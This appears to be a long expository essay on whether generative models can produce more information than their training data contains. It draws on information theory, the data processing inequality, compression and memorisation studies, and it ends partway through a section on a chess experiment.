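# Can larger generative models produce more information than their training data contains?

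## What is being asked, and the background it needs

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material. Developers train it by adjusting its numbers, called parameters, to fit a large collection of material of the same kind, called the training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text. Developers keep making these models larger, and the larger ones do things that the smaller ones could not. That raises the question of whether a model can produce more information than its training data contains.

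Some people argue that no generative model, whatever its size, can produce more information than its training data contains. The commentary site Mind Matters (2023) argued that training applies one mathematical function to the dataset and generating applies another, and that a function's output never has more entropy (roughly, unpredictability) than its input. Others reply that working something out is also a way to gain information, and that programs can do this.

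AlphaZero, a chess program from the company DeepMind, makes a flat "no" hard to accept. It was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported superhuman play within 24 hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than the best humans, AlphaZero then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). The rules of chess fit on a page, but the trained program's parameters take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and the value of each piece in a given position. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call the source of that information "surprisingly tricky"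 to pin down, because the standard mathematical theories of information seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

AlphaZero is an extreme case, since it had no training data in the ordinary sense. Most generative models have a great deal of it.

### Training, sampling and scale

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from language models, which are generative models of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In the text collections studied by Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, a token averages four to five characters. Given a run of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. One family of downloadable models has 201,088 candidate tokens, according to its documentation, OpenAI's *gpt oss*.

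Training compares those probabilities with real text. Suppose a passage begins "The kettle began to", and the model gives "boil" a probability of 1/2, "whistle" 1/4, "hum" 1/8 and "leak" 1/8. If the next word is "whistle", the penalty is log₂(1/p) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where p is the probability the model gave that word. The penalty would have been 1 bit for "boil" and 3 bits for "leak". The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text. The training software then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have lowered the loss, moves every parameter a little in the better direction, and goes on to the next batch of text.

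A model that spread its probability evenly over 201,088 tokens would have a loss of 17.6 bits per token. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a much lower loss, about 3.7 bits per token, for a trained model with a different vocabulary. The model was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, tested on 925 short stories from the forum Reddit.

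A model's loss on a text also measures how long a message is needed to send that text to someone who has the same model. The sender encodes each token according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 1/4 takes about 2 bits, and better prediction makes the message shorter. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can describe the core of modern AI as "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data, and why people who doubt that models produce anything new so often call them compressed copies of their training data.

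Loss figures for commercial models used to be secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's own, measured on a fixed sample of its code that the models had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trend lines to those figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. So models are getting better at prediction faster than before, but this doesn't show whether better prediction amounts to more information.

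A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that solve a problem or please a user. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that the loss figures do not depend on this second stage. Distinguishing the two stages matters here too, because rewards can carry information that the original text did not contain.

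To produce text, the software runs the same prediction, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is older than the computers that now do it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, sampled from books. He opened one at random and picked a word, turned to another page and read until he found that word again, wrote down the word that followed it, and then repeated the search with the new word. The result includes the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Every pair of neighbouring words came from a printed page, but very likely no page contained the whole phrase.

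A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the kettle boils in 73 percent of draws instead of 50, and leaks in less than 5 percent. At T = 2 it boils in 37 percent and leaks in 18. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token every time. Temperature changes a model's output but not its parameters, so it doesn't change what the model has learned.

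A model's scale is the number of parameters it has and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Strictly, a larger model is one with more parameters, but developers tend to increase all three together, and they use formulas called scaling laws to predict how far the loss will fall. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards, has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. That is more than 7,000 tokens per parameter, so the model cannot store all its training text word for word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 7 × 10²² operations for this model.

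### Bits about a die

Two quantities from Shannon's theory do most of the work in this debate. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of something uncertain. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another.

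Someone rolls an eight-sided die behind a screen. Each face has probability 1/8, so the entropy of the roll is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A witness with poor eyesight writes down a number. Half the time it is the true roll, and half the time it is one too high (with 8 becoming 1). A reader who sees "5" on the note knows that the roll was 5 or 4, with equal probability. That leaves 1 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty, so the note carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits of mutual information with the roll. The entropy of the note is still 3 bits, since all eight numbers are equally likely to appear on it, and the third bit comes from the witness's random errors.

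Suppose a clerk who never saw the die copies the note. An exact copy carries the same 2 bits about the roll. If the clerk, like the witness, writes the next number up half the time, then a "5" on the copy means the roll was 4 with probability 1/2, and 5 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. The remaining uncertainty is 1.5 bits, and the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 1.5.

| What the reader has | Entropy of what is on paper | Bits about the roll |
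|---|---|---|
| The witness's note | 3 | 2 |
| An exact copy of the note | 3 | 2 |
| A careless copy of the note | 3 | 1.5 |
| An exact copy, with three coin tosses written beside it | 6 | 2 |
| The notes of two such witnesses, each with a separate view of the die | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The last two rows matter most for what follows. The clerk can double the entropy of the paper by tossing coins, but this tells the reader nothing more about the die. A second witness does help, because the two notes differ half the time, and the reader can then work out the roll exactly. Averaged over both cases, only half a bit of uncertainty remains. Nothing the clerk does can reduce the reader's uncertainty in this way, because the clerk cannot see the die.

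Here the die is the world, the note is the training data, and the clerk is the model. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a reader can take in everything on the note at a glance, which nobody can do with a trillion words or with the rules of chess.

### A page of random letters

Producing more information would be trivial if information meant only entropy, because random text has high entropy even though it tells a reader nothing. Shannon printed a line of such text, beginning XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ, that he made by choosing each character with equal probability from the 26 letters and the space. Each character has an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, while ordinary English has about 1 bit per character because much of it is predictable from what came before. A page of 3,000 random characters therefore has an entropy of more than 14,000 bits, nearly five times the roughly 3,000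 bits in a page of prose of the same length.

Shannon knew this and did not regard it as a defect. He was designing telephone and telegraph systems, which have to transmit whatever the customer sends, and he called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The mathematician Warren Weaver repeated the warning when he introduced the theory to a wider public. He writes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information.

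A model can learn nothing from the random page except that all 27 characters are equally common. Once its parameters reflect that, the loss stops falling, however long the training goes on. English has more structure to learn. The estimate of 1 bit per character goes back to a game in which Shannon had people guess the next character of a text, and Scheibner and colleagues observe that developers now train language models for essentially this skill. They also found that in several kinds of text the bits per character keep falling as a model sees more of the preceding text, out to roughly 10,000 characters, so prose has structure even at that range.

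Changing a model's temperature shows the same thing. In the kettle example, raising it from 0.5 to 2 increases the entropy of the next word from about 1.2 bits to about 1.9. The generated text describes the kettle as leaking more often, but nobody learns anything about kettles from it. Any claim that a model produces "more information" than its data therefore has to specify what kind of information is meant, what it is about, and who it is for.

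### Three questions that run together

Suppose a training set consists of two sentences from different documents: "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cal". A model trained on them produces "Ana is taller than Cal". Has the model produced more information than its training data contained?

The comparison between Ana and Cal is plainly new relative to any single training item, because neither document settles it alone. Shannon's sentence about the English writer is new in this sense too, which suggests that the test is a weak one; a combination can be new but worthless.

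Whether a model has produced more information than its whole training set contains depends on the reader. Someone who immediately sees everything that follows from the two sentences already had the third, while someone who had not put them together learns something from it. This difference hardly matters in the example with three people, but it is enormous in chess. Chess is finite, so its rules already settle, for every position, which side can force a win or whether neither can. Everything AlphaZero discovered about the game therefore followed from the rules, yet generations of strong players who knew those rules had not found it.

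The remaining question is whether an output can contain more about the world than the training set reveals. Suppose the model produces "Ana is 1.80 metres tall". The two training sentences do not determine her height. The output might happen to be right, as the clerk's coin might happen to match the die, but a reader has no grounds for believing it unless somebody measures Ana. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) states more generally that randomness inside a training procedure adds nothing about the source of the data unless it is tied to something correlated with that source. Adding parameters alone does not meet this condition, but using a laboratory result or the result of a program's tests can.

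These answers can differ for the same output, and a model's output can be useful even if the answer to the last question is "no". *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) examines models that learn from a limited set of recorded trajectories and then generate more of them. The generated trajectories contain no information about the system beyond what was in the recordings. They can still improve estimates of how the system behaves, because the model smooths out some of the random variation in a small sample, though it also adds its own bias. Generating more trajectories helps only up to a point, because it cannot remove the error that comes from the model and the limited recordings it learned from.

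## The argument that processing cannot add information

A clerk who copies a witness's note about a die can lose information about the die but cannot add any. The data processing inequality is a theorem that extends this limit to every kind of processing, including the training of a generative model. Because the theorem itself is not in dispute, it is the strongest support for the view that a model cannot produce more information than its training data contains. People disagree about whether its conditions fit the models in use, and whether its measure of information is the right one for this question.

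### The theorem and its proof

Let W be the world, or the part of it in question, D the training data, M the trained model and O its output. The theorem applies if these form a Markov chain, written W → D → M → O, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The clerk's copy meets this condition because, if the note reads "5", the clerk is equally likely to copy it correctly whether the die showed 4 or 5.

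The proof needs one more piece of notation. I(W; M | D) is the number of bits that M adds about W for a reader who already has D. A reader who receives both the data and the model learns the same total in whichever order they arrive. This is the chain rule:

I(W; D) + I(W; M | D) = I(W; M) + I(W; D | M)

In a Markov chain, the model tells a reader who already has the data nothing further about the world, so I(W; M | D) is zero. Rearranging gives

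I(W; M) = I(W; D) − I(W; D | M)

Mutual information is never negative, so the model cannot have more of it with the world than the data has. The same steps, applied to the world, the model and the output, complete the result:

I(W; O) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

In the die example, the note carried 2 bits of information about the roll, and the careless copy carried 1.5. The missing half-bit is I(W; D | M), the information about the roll that a reader of the copy would still gain from seeing the note.

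Processing data does not always lose information about a given question. Someone who wants to know how often a coin lands heads can replace a record of 100 tosses with the number of heads, because the order of the tosses does not matter. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* calls such a summary a sufficient statistic, for which the two sides of the inequality are equal. A model far smaller than its training data could therefore, in principle, keep all the information in that data about some question.

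The proof does not depend on the number of parameters or the training method, so the same limit applies to a billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter model trained on the same data.

### How people have used it

The Mind Matters article relied on entropy, which a model can raise just by choosing words at random. A version of the argument based on mutual information is harder to answer. A question posted on HACKER Q&A describes a chain from "the entirety of universal knowledge" to the dataset, the trained model and the output. The question reverses the inequalities (the output should share the most information with the model and the least with the world), but its intended conclusion is the usual one, that processing cannot add information. It also states an assumption that other versions leave out, that the user's input adds no information.

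Davis Blalock, who writes the newsletter dblalock, used the argument to ask whether language models really benefit from training on text generated by other models. Several papers had reported that they do, but by the data processing inequality, such text should contain nothing about the world that the generating model's training set lacked.

Blalock gave several answers. Sometimes the first model had learned from better data than the second, and its outputs passed on some of what it had learned. Small gains could come from regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the accidents of a small sample. Adding slightly blurred copies of the data before fitting a line has this effect, although the copies contain nothing new. Blalock's preferred answer is filtering, in which developers keep only the generated examples that pass some test. In one of the papers, a model that wrote its own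 programming puzzles improved much more when it trained only on solutions that worked.

The post concludes from this that with a good enough model and filter, "we aren't limited by the information processing inequality". That goes too far. A reader commented that in another of the papers, the filter included two more trained models and a task definition written by people, so the developers' "free lunch" depended on these other inputs. The theorem still held in that case, but it applied to all the inputs together rather than to one model's training set alone.

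*Lossy Loops* (2025) applies the argument to a series of generative models, each trained on the previous one's output. It treats each model as a noisy communication channel and predicts that information about the original data decays exponentially, by 18 to 33 percent a round. The data processing inequality implies only that the information cannot increase. A chain of perfect copies would lose nothing, so the rate of decay has to be measured, and the paper reports no measurements of it.

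Spelled out, the argument against new information has three premises:

1. A model's output depends on the world only through its training data.
2. The information that matters is mutual information about the world.
3. Models already hold nearly all the information that their training data reveals.

The first two are enough to show that the training data sets a limit. The claim that a larger model would add nothing to a smaller one also requires the third.

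### Prompts, tools and people

Premise 1 fails once a user types a prompt. Suppose a user writes that Ana is 1.80 metres tall and that Ben is 12 centimetres shorter, and asks for Ben's height. The model answers "1.68 metres", which is information about the world that no training document needs to have contained. With the prompt P included, the limit becomes I(W; D, P), which can be higher than I(W; D). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write the inequality in this wider form from the start, including background information as well as the observations.

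A model can also get new information after training, from tools or from users. One that looks up today's weather can report it correctly even if its training ended a year ago. The essayist Gwern, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, points to users who give a model their private documents and publish what it writes. A blog post made this way may be the only public trace of those documents, and a later model can learn from it.

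People also add information when they choose among outputs. Someone who reads 1,024 outputs and keeps one can convey at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits by that choice, so Gwern puts the gain at under 10 bits. That is far less than a training set contains, though a correction that points out a mistake can be more useful than its length suggests. A laboratory test can also add whatever information in its result the data had not already settled.

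Even a single model's training data is less clearly defined than the argument requires. OpenAI has said that it deleted the datasets used to train GPT-3, one of its early language models. Gwern observes that text written by GPT-3 may therefore pass on facts from books that its successors were never trained on.

A defender of the argument can reply that in all these cases somebody else supplied the information and the model only passed it on. That fairly describes the example of Ben's height, but the reply changes the claim. The limit is now everything that has reached the model by any route, instead of the training data alone, and it rises whenever someone connects the model to an instrument, a database or another person.

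### Random choices

A model's sampler looks like one more input, since it makes the same model give different answers to the same prompt. It does not raise the limit. Let R be all the random numbers that the software uses in training and sampling. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* applies the chain rule again:

I(W; D, R) = I(W; D) + I(W; R | D)

The random numbers have no connection with the world, so the last term is zero. Finzi and colleagues note that in practice samplers use pseudorandom number generators, which calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed could reproduce the output exactly.

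Random choices, such as the clerk's coin tosses, do create information of another kind. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two kinds. Noël (2026), in *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, describes the information that random choices add as "completely irrelevant to anything that came before".

Random choices can add a lot of information to a model's output. Zhong and colleagues measured about 3.7 bits per token for human stories, so a model that writes a 1,000-token story with the same unpredictability makes about 3,700 bits' worth of random choices. If the story includes an invented town, those choices determine the town's name, its streets and who lives there. None of this was in the training data, so in this sense the model has produced more information than it received. Readers learn more about the story from these details, but nothing about any real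 town.

Once published, the story is part of the world, and a later model can learn what happens in it, just as models learn the plots of novels. Information about the invented town can spread only to things that come after the story.

Random guesses about the real world, such as guesses at Ana's height, become useful only when there is a way to test them and choose among them.

### Questions with only one possible answer

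Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, such as uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. The number 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime in every possible case, so the statement that it is prime has probability 1 and an entropy of 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Mutual information with something can never exceed its entropy, so nothing, including a complete proof, carries any information in Shannon's sense about whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime.

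If T is a theorem, the data processing inequality becomes

I(T; O) ≤ I(T; M) ≤ I(T; D), or 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0

This is true, but it would be true whether models could prove every theorem or none, so it does not limit what a model can discover in mathematics. Premise 2 fails here because a person who reads a proof learns something important that mutual information does not measure.

Finzi and colleagues draw the same consequence from Shannon's definitions, in which only random things can contain information. The rules of chess are not random, so AlphaZero's discoveries contain no information under Shannon's theory. Gwern considers a related case, a language model trained on games played by the chess program Stockfish. The rules already imply everything in the games, yet the model learns to play fairly well without searching through future moves. It gets the results of Stockfish's calculations from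 the games and does not have to repeat the calculations itself.

One could defend the premise by giving mathematical statements probabilities that reflect human ignorance, but this requires a definition of information that accounts for computing time. Under such a definition, the data processing inequality no longer holds in its usual form. For example, someone who has never seen the number 2⁶¹ − 1 might reasonably give it a probability between 0 and 1 of being prime. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from the axioms, however long the derivation.

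Most practical questions require both observation and calculation. To find out whether a bridge will carry a certain truck, somebody has to measure the strength of its steel and then do a calculation, which requires no further observation. If the training data lacks the strength of the steel, no amount of processing will supply it. If the data includes the necessary measurements, then in the sense used by the data processing inequality, it already contains the answer, even if no engineer has ever worked it out.

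### How close models are to the limit

The data processing inequality limits how much a model can learn from its data. Premise 3 assumes that the model learned nearly that much, which the inequality does not imply.

Zenil and colleagues show with a simple example how far apart they can be. Imagine a file with 1,024 entries, all of them 0 except for a single 1. The unknown fact is the position of the 1, which could be anywhere with equal probability. The complete file settles it, so the file contains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits about it. Now let a learner read only the first b of the n entries. If the 1 is among them, the learner has the answer. If not, n − b positions remain possible. On average the learner gains

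log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

| Entries read, out of 1,024 | Bits learned about the position, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 5.5 |
| 768 | 8 |
| 1,023 | 10 |

The file and the 10-bit limit are the same in every row. A learner that has read 256 entries can more than triple what it knows without new data, and no theorem rules this out.

Zenil and colleagues argue that language models will not improve themselves indefinitely by training on their own text, yet they write that the conservation of information "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". Two learners with the same data can both stay within this limit and still differ greatly in what they find. Gwern, who is much more optimistic about models trained on the output of other models, likewise says that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because what a learner gets from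 a dataset depends on how much computation it uses.

Several empirical results suggest that language models are well below their limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how to train language models when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. Regularisation, averaging the predictions of several models, and distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, all improved the results. In self-distillation, the two models are of the same kind and neither has an outside source of facts, so the improvement must come from better use of the same text. The paper concludes that gains are still available from training methods that use data efficiently.

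Noël cites another such result, by Ni and colleagues, about diffusion language models. These learn to fill in words missing from anywhere in a text, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next word. When distinct text was limited, the diffusion models overtook the ordinary ones by training on it more times, and they did so earlier when the models were larger. The text evidently contained something that the ordinary models had not learned but that a different kind of training could extract.

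The experiments in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* show the same thing on a small scale. The training data was a single simulated recording of 100,000 points, which the researchers cut into windows of 1,024 points. Windows laid end to end would have given 97 training examples, but the researchers started a new window every 10 points and obtained about 10,000. The overlapping windows added no information about the molecule, but each shifted window served as a new example for the networks, which needed the larger number to learn from. Starting a window every 2 or 5 points made the results worse.

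Nobody can calculate I(W; D) for a large collection of web text, so we don't know how much more information about the world larger models could extract from it. The falling loss of newer models does not answer this, because developers usually increase data and parameters together. But premise 3 does not follow from the theorem, because a larger model may produce more information about the world than a smaller one trained on the same data if the smaller one did not extract all the information available.

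### Estimates from generated samples

Statisticians have a version of the inequality that applies when someone fits a generative model to a small sample, generates a much larger sample from it, and uses the larger sample to estimate an unknown number θ. This version uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observations changes as θ changes. The variance of an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, cannot be smaller than 1 divided by the Fisher information.

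Each toss of a fair coin provides 4 units of Fisher information about the probability of heads. A hundred tosses provide 400, so the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/√400 = 0.05. Suppose the hundred tosses give 60 heads. A model fitted to them produces heads with probability 0.6, and a million tosses generated from it will include about 600,000 heads. An analyst who treated these as real tosses would report a standard error of 0.0005 and conclude that the coin is unfair. But the real coin may well be fair, because the million tosses only measure the model's probability of heads, which the analyst already knew to be 0.6.

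Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove this in general. Let X be the real sample and S the generated one. The probability of obtaining both is

p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) × p(S | X)

The second factor does not depend on θ, because the generator has access only to X. Fisher information is calculated from the derivatives of the logarithm of this probability with respect to θ, so the second factor drops out. X and S together therefore have the same Fisher information as X alone, and S alone has at most as much. Dale and colleagues warn that a recipient who does not know how many real cases a generated dataset is based on cannot tell how informative it is.

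*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* derives the matching limit on precision. If the real sample contains N independent observations, each with Fisher information J, then every unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 1/(N × J), however many generated samples the analyst adds. The paper compares generating more samples to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail.

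The limit applies only to unbiased estimates, so a biased estimate can be more accurate. In the coin example, the analyst could report the average of the observed frequency and 1/2, which gives 0.55 for 60 heads. For a fair coin, this rule halves the standard error from 0.05 to 0.025. For a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, the estimate will be near 0.65, about 0.15 too low. The rule accepts some bias in exchange for less random variation, which reduces the overall error if most coins are roughly fair. A generative model that smooths its training data makes the same kind of trade, and in this sense it acts as regularisation.

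In the molecular experiments, the best generator, trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated motion, gave estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation, or 2.5 to 5 times its training data. The error in such estimates comes from random variation among the generated samples, variation in the outcome of training, and bias. Generating more samples reduces only the first, so the total error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of generated motion.

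Using a larger network did not overcome this limit. The researchers had to match each network's size to the single recording, because a network that was too small could not represent the motion and one that was too large fitted quirks specific to that recording. For the best type of generator, cutting the number of parameters to about a sixteenth changed the error by only a factor of a few. According to the paper, a generator needs something from outside the recording to add information, such as data from other simulations or known physical laws.

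Dale and colleagues give an example of outside knowledge entering through generated data. Suppose a faulty recorder drops every second head. If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, the record will typically show 25 heads and 50 tails, giving an estimated probability of heads of one third. An analyst who knows about the fault can add 25 artificial heads, which brings the estimate back to one half. The artificial heads improve the estimate because they add the analyst's knowledge of the fault, which the record does not contain.

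## What a compressed model keeps, loses and corrects

The data processing inequality limits how much a model can know about the world, but it does not determine which parts of the training data the model keeps. It is partly right to call a model a compressed copy of its data that keeps what fits in its parameters and blurs the rest. Prediction and compression are equivalent, and measurements confirm that models are far too small to store all their training text. But the comparison fails when the data follows a rule, or when many people describe the same thing and make different mistakes.

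### Predicting and compressing are the same task

The training penalty for an item with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which is also the ideal code length for that item. Arithmetic coding comes within 2 bits of the ideal for a whole message, however long it is.

It assigns each possible message its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1. In the kettle example from the introduction, "boil" has a probability of 1/2 and "whistle" 1/4, so the encoder gives "boil" the stretch from 0 to 0.5, "whistle" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other two words the rest. If the next word is "whistle", the encoder keeps that stretch and divides it among the words that could follow. Suppose the model gives "loudly" a probability of 1/4 and the encoder puts it first. The two words together get the stretch from 0.5 to 0.5625, which contains exactly the numbers that begin 0.1000 in binary. The encoder sends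 1000, which is 4 bits, or 2 for each word. A receiver with the same model divides the line in the same way and recovers both words.

Conversely, a compressor that shortens a text to L bits in effect assigns that text a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so even gzip, a common file compression program, can generate text.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used language models as compressors in this way. One of them, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, was trained mainly on text, but it reduced small greyscale pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photograph pieces to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 percent.

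These figures leave out the size of the model, which a receiver also needs. Counting it changes the result completely, as the figures for a one-gigabyte file of Wikipedia text show:

| Compressor | Compressed size, percent of original | With the parameters included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Small language model, 200,000 parameters | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Small language model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
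| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |

Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so storing them to compress a one-gigabyte file makes no sense. Their size matters much less for a large training set. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A lossless copy of that text would take about 7,000 gigabytes at the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured for human stories, and the parameters would add only 16 gigabytes.

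But the copy is exact only with those 7,000 gigabytes of code, which nobody ships with a chatbot. Users get only the 16 gigabytes of parameters, so if a chatbot is a copy of its training data, the copy is missing nearly all of that data.

### The blurred image of the web

Lossless compression lets a reader recover the original exactly, while lossy compression permanently discards some of it. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is lossy, and a heavily compressed JPEG looks blurred.

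The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compared chatbots to compressed images. His main example is a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same. Blurred labels would have alerted the workers to the problem, but the copied labels were sharp, which made the errors harder to notice.

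Chiang argues that a chatbot's false statements arise in the same way. The model has kept the gist of the web and lost most of the details. When asked for a missing detail, it produces something plausible, written as fluently as everything else. This part of the comparison holds up well. It explains why the errors are hard to spot without the original, and why we should expect more of them about obscure facts than about famous ones.

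### How much the parameters can store

Chiang asks readers to imagine a server with room for one percent of the web's text. Real models have much less room than that.

Morris and colleagues measured storage by training small language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits and no pattern that would help predict it. If a trained model could encode the sequences in fewer bits, the reduction had to come from what its parameters had stored. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the total reduction stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Most of the models stored between 3 and 4 bits per parameter, and the figure usually quoted is 3.6.

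Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not store data. These figures are minimums, because a better training method might store more. They also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models memorising random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

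For the model with 8 billion parameters, the arithmetic is as follows:

- At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits.
- At 3.7 bits per token, its 15 trillion training tokens contain about 55 trillion bits.
- It therefore has room for about one part in 1,900 of its training text, or 0.002 bits per token.

With the 2026 figure of 0.78 bits, the share falls to about one part in 8,900. To store everything at 3.6 bits, a model would need roughly 15 trillion parameters, about one for every token. This assumes that the figure from very small models also applies to very large ones, which nobody has shown. The shares are averages. A passage that appears thousands of times on the web has to be stored only once, so a model can reproduce famous texts word for word and still lose almost everything else.

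Limited capacity can also help a model generalise. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, the models first memorised individual passages. Once the dataset outgrew their capacity, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. The researchers think this happens because a model without room for every passage has to use the same stored information for many of them, so it stores what they have in common.

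A second test supports this. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it could produce the rest. Models trained on the largest datasets, with duplicates removed, completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general patterns rather than stored copies.

### Data that follows a rule

Chiang discusses the kind of data that his comparison fits least well, such as a file containing a million worked sums. The best way to compress the file is to discover the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which can then reproduce the whole file. The program also gives correct answers to sums that were never in the file, whereas a blurred photograph can't show the parts of a scene outside the frame.

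There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need hundreds of billions of billions of parameters to store the sum of each pair separately, but the rule for adding them, including carrying, can be written in a few lines.

Chiang replied that GPT-3 had not found the rule. It could add two-digit numbers but got only about 10 percent of five-digit problems right, apparently because it did not carry. That was a fair objection to a model from 2020, but later models do such sums easily. Chiang also noted that even GPT-3's correct answers were mostly absent from the web. How far a model can go beyond its data in this way depends on whether it has found a rule or only approximated one, and the size of its training set does not determine which.

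Chiang also proposed a test of his comparison. Resaving a JPEG makes it worse each time, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep text written by chatbots out of the training data for its next model, GPT-4. If models ever produced text good enough to train their successors, he wrote, the comparison would no longer apply. Developers now do train models on text from other models, and the previous section described cases in which this helped. These cases show that a model's output can be more useful for training than a degraded copy would be. Most of them involved a better teacher model or a filter that removed bad examples, however, so they do not show that unfiltered output is as good as the original.

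### How pooling corrects errors

A compressed photograph is made from one original and cannot be more accurate than it, but training data often contains many accounts of the same thing, each with different mistakes.

Suppose a number of people answer the same yes-or-no question, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. With three people, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

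0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The advantage grows with the number of people, as long as each is right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, pooling their answers makes the result less accurate.

| Number of people | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
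| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, one person's answer carries only 0.03 bits of information about the truth, while the majority verdict of 101 people carries about 0.85 bits. That is more than any single answer carries, but no more than all 101 answers carry together.

A language model trained on many such answers learns to give the right one a probability of about 60 percent. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model is right 60 percent of the time, no better than the people it learned from. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 69 percent of the time, and near zero it gives the majority's answer every time.

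Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on plain-text records of human games from the website Lichess. The models received no board positions, rules or information about the players' strength. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

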